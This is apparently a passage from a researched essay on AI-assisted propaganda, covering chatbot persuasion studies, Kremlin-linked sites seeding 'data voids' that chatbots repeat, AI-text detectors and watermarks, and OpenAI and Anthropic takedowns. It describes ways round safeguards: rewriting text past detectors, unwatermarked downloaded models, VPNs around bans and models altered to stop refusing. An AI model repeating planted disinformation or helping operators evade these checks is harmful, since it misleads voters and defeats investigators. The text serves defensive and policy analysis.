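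Two large studies from 2025 suggest that they were right to worry. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters chat with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found conversations roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive than a static message.

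The American shifts fit Goldstein's expectation that people would be harder to move on candidates than on obscure foreign-policy claims, though the scales differ too much for an exact comparison. They also fit Tomz's argument, since a shift of a few points could matter in a close race. But the researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbots. A foreign propagandist would still face the distribution problem of getting voters to talk to theirs.

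Propagandists may be able to avoid that problem by influencing the chatbots people already use. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web on such a subject may find little except sites made to spread disinformation. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 answers analysed for each. The researchers chose subjects where they expected this weakness, so the rate for ordinary political questions is probably much lower, and nobody knows how many people ask about the obscure ones. Still, a fake news site with no human readers could influence people through chatbots, and counts of likes and shares wouldn't measure that influence.

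## Detection, and what platforms and AI developers might do

Grossman expects investigators to have trouble recognising AI-written propaganda from the text alone. Detection software has improved much since Grossman last spoke about this in 2023, and the best tools now rarely flag human writing as AI-written. But they still miss a lot of text that AI has rewritten, and they can't distinguish propaganda from harmless, everyday AI text. Some of the clearest exposures of 2026 came instead from operators' careless mistakes and from what they typed into ChatGPT.

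### Why the text may stop giving operators away

In the 2021 chapter, Grossman and two co-authors argue that language models make phrase searches less useful, since a model can write a new article for every fake news site. Linvill applied the same idea to social media posts when he warned about a message reworded a thousand times. He added that some operations may only want to flood a platform until real conversation becomes impossible, and the quality of the writing hardly matters for that. In the 2024 policy brief, Goldstein, Grossman and their colleagues say that articles in varied styles read like the views of separate people and are harder to trace to one source.

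Asked about detection at the April 2023 webinar, Grossman said that an essay by an unsophisticated user, such as a high school student, was easier to detect, but that with sophisticated actors "at the moment, there's no good way to detect it", according to Washington Monthly. The quotation doesn't include a reason for the difference. A likely one is that students often hand in a model's raw output to a teacher who knows how they normally write, while a propagandist can edit the draft and publish it under a new name.

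The words "at the moment" limit the claim to 2023. In June of that year, NPR reported that detectors such as GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier often failed, and that no AI company was watermarking its text.

### How good detectors have become

In the 2021 chapter, Grossman and the two co-authors were more hopeful about software than about human investigators. They expected that models good at writing text might also be good at recognising machine-written text, which has its own statistical patterns. They thought such detectors could learn about a new tactic from human feedback, whereas older ones needed retraining.

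Tests from 2026 largely support them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 unedited AI texts, including news articles and Reddit posts. Both tools classified every text correctly, although with only 200 human texts, that result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best closed general-purpose models now match specialised detectors and almost never misclassify human writing as AI-generated. One of these models, Sol, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

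Rewritten text is harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. But it labelled many AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the share depended strongly on which model rewrote them. Scientific abstracts differ from news stories, but this test is closer to what propagandists do than a test on unedited text, since both DC Weekly and Storm-1516 used models to rewrite existing articles.

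The same difficulty affects the student essays in Grossman's comparison. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rates were very low when the researchers counted only essays it labelled as AI-written, but rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. A school or platform that wants to catch edited AI text will therefore wrongly accuse more people.

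The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) is more pessimistic and calls detection tools increasingly inadequate. It cites a finding that AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases evaluated. That finding seems to describe human readers, and if so, it is little evidence of how well software detects AI-generated text.

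A larger problem is that an accurate AI detector doesn't detect propaganda. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform carries ten million posts a day. AI wrote one million of them, and 1,000 of those belong to an influence operation. A detector that catches 70% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.02% of human text would flag about 702,000 posts:

- about 699,300 harmless posts that AI did write
- 1,800 posts that people wrote themselves
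- 700 posts from the influence operation

Only about one flagged post in 1,000 would be propaganda. The 1,800 people would also have reason to complain, and the 2021 chapter warns that users in unusual cases will find it hard to get such mistakes corrected.

The chapter also predicts an arms race between people who generate harmful text and people who detect it. It gives some reason for optimism, since large platforms have more money than most attackers and most attackers would have to rely on someone else's model. But it also notes that attackers could use a model to produce new text quickly until some of it got past a detector.

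### Watermarks

A watermark makes detection easier if the developer cooperates. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. A watermarking system uses a secret key to favour some of those choices, too slightly for a reader to notice. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more of the favoured choices than chance would produce.

Text watermarks are now in wide use. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) lists it as applying from August 2026. Anthropic marks text from models released after 2 August 2026 by default, and users can't opt out. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that by 8 November the company also listed watermarks for two older models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.

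Anthropic says its watermark survives light edits but not a complete rewrite. In September the company offered its detection tool only to selected organisations, so most investigators could not have checked a suspicious article. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) also cites Anthropic's warning that a watermark shows that Claude was involved, but doesn't distinguish an article Claude wrote from one that a human wrote and Claude heavily edited.

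None of this helps much against an operator who avoids watermarked models. Icard and colleagues call watermarking unsuitable for adversarial settings because it requires access to the system that generates the text. Someone who runs a downloaded model decides whether it adds a watermark.

### The mistakes that exposed AI in Storm-1516

Icard and colleagues had no watermark to look for when they studied the campaign's French websites. The 238 articles they flagged contained three kinds of leftovers from the writing process:

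- In 115 articles, the model commented on its own task, for example by noting that the original article did not mention Macron.
- In 81, most of them on one website, it took on a requested identity, often an expert with "over 30 years of experience".
- The other 42 were the articles with stray English.

Phrase searches would also have worked on part of the collection. After removing duplicates, the researchers found that nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a set of French press articles. The operators reused text even though, as the 2021 chapter predicted, they had a tool that could write every article from scratch.

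The researchers also tried to identify the model, using a method called RAIDAR. It rests on the idea that a model asked to rewrite a text makes fewer changes if a machine wrote the original. The score for each rewrite is

similarity = 1 − (character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

so 200 edits to a 1,000-character article that stays the same length give a score of 0.8. Seven models rewrote both the propaganda and the press articles. Five of them changed the propaganda less, including all three Llama 3 versions that Insikt Group, a threat-research team, had already named as likely sources. But the difference was largest for Mistral, a model nobody had suspected. The gap between the two collections also accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores, so the method could not settle who wrote a single article.

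This is good evidence that AI helped write the articles, but it doesn't provide a way to find unknown campaigns. Insikt Group and VIGINUM, the French agency for foreign digital interference, had exposed the websites before the study began. Icard and colleagues point out that the absence of leaked instructions doesn't prove that a person wrote an article, since a more careful operator would have removed them.

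Other operators still plagiarize. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's August 2026 ban of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's site came from elsewhere online. OpenAI's models had not written the site's content, so an AI detector might have missed the copying, while a phrase search would have exposed it.

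### What platforms can do

Social media companies can look at how accounts behave. The 2023 NPR story lists several signals that remain useful when AI writes the posts, including large batches of accounts created at the same time and networks that amplify each other's messages. In the Libyan case, six pages were created on one day, which is suspicious whether people or AI write the posts.

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Russian-linked operation in which some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought the main reason was probably the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Platforms may therefore achieve more by removing a network's most popular accounts than by filtering AI text.

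AI can also weaken some behavioural signals. Musser told NPR that a model can keep fake accounts posting ordinary, human-sounding messages until a campaign needs them, which makes the accounts less likely to be caught. It is less clear how better writing would hide a shared creation date or a sudden jump in followers across a cluster of accounts.

Operations that use real publications are harder for platforms to catch. If a fake journalist persuades a genuine website to run an article, the website's own account and its readers may share it, so it can spread without any fake accounts. An editor who insists on a video call with a new contributor would have a better chance of stopping it.

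### What AI developers can do

Developers can see things that platforms and outside investigators can't, because operators use chatbots for much more than writing posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, is the best example so far. It covers the Russian think-tank operation in Latin America, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, which it calls Bogus Bylines.

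The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees produced much of the center's published research, apparently in good faith. Even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged that work, because people wrote it.

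The operators used ChatGPT to prepare reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably controlled the center. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the operatives' updates to their bosses revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI also found signs of a connection to Politology, a reported successor to the Prigozhin operations that Grossman investigated in 2019. Hiring local staff who don't know their employer is close to what Grossman then called franchising.

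The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one recording from May 2026, during protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

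The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the US–Iran conflict to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the journalists' names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches. They also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies.

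OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on its six-point impact scale, while most earlier operations scored 1 or 2. OpenAI was rating operations it had caught itself, and official denials show that a claim spread, not that people believed it. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, but that AI had made some of the work easier.

The case also shows that a ban can come late. The first Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, 15 months before the company published its findings. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, but the Russian operators got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. Banned operators lose access to ChatGPT but keep their website and staff.

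Anthropic does similar work. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO counts nine influence operations among the cases. Anthropic says platforms can detect an operation once its posts circulate, whereas a developer may see it "while the operation is still being built". In one early-stage example, Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, according to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026).

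A banned operator can move to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic disrupted to the people behind one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A refusal may not stop an operation either. According to OpenAI's February 2026 findings, ChatGPT refused to help a user connected to Chinese law enforcement plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own systems.

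Open-weight models limit developers' control the most. Once an operator has downloaded the files, the developer can't read the prompts or close an account, and other people can alter the model so that it no longer refuses requests. Insikt Group thinks Storm-1516 used versions of Llama 3 altered in this way. In the 2021 chapter, Grossman and two co-authors hoped that most attackers would depend on systems run by larger companies. Open-weight models make that less likely. The chapter also warned that developers would have little control over attackers with the money to build their own model, but an operator no longer needs that much money to avoid a developer's control.

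### What Grossman and colleagues recommended

Of Grossman's publications, the 2024 brief comes closest to policy advice. Its five authors want policymakers, platforms, researchers and civil society groups to recognise the risk of cheap, persuasive propaganda. They ask for research on newer models, conversations with chatbots, audio, and ways to reduce the harm, but they don't recommend a particular law or technical measure. The large chatbot experiments of 2025 have since supplied some of that research.

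The January 2023 report, which Grossman did not write, is the better source for specific measures. A summary of it by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, divides an AI-assisted operation into four stages and lists ways to intervene at each.

| Stage | Examples of measures | Situation in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone builds a model | Plant traces in training data that make the model's output detectable; control access to AI hardware | Capable models without reliable traces are already available to download |
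| Propagandists get access to it | Set stricter rules for use; develop norms for releasing models | OpenAI and Anthropic ban accounts, but can't control open-weight models |
| They spread the content | Have platforms and AI companies identify AI content together; require "proof of personhood" to post | EU law requires marking, and Anthropic watermarks text |
| Readers form beliefs | Run media literacy campaigns; give consumers AI tools | The US government has reduced its efforts to warn the public |

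Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues don't endorse any of these measures. They suggest asking whether each is technically feasible, whether institutions could realistically adopt it, what harm it might do and how much it would reduce the threat. Proof of personhood, which would make users show that they are real people, does poorly on the last two questions because it could endanger dissidents who need to post anonymously and because the Social Research Center's employees would have passed the check.

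The cutbacks have mostly affected people outside the AI companies. Axios reported in August 2025 that the US government was pulling back from debunking and raising awareness of influence campaigns, and SIO had already stopped its election research. That leaves the public more dependent on what OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish about their own users. OpenAI did not name any of the outlets that ran the Iranian articles, so their readers cannot easily find out which ones they were.
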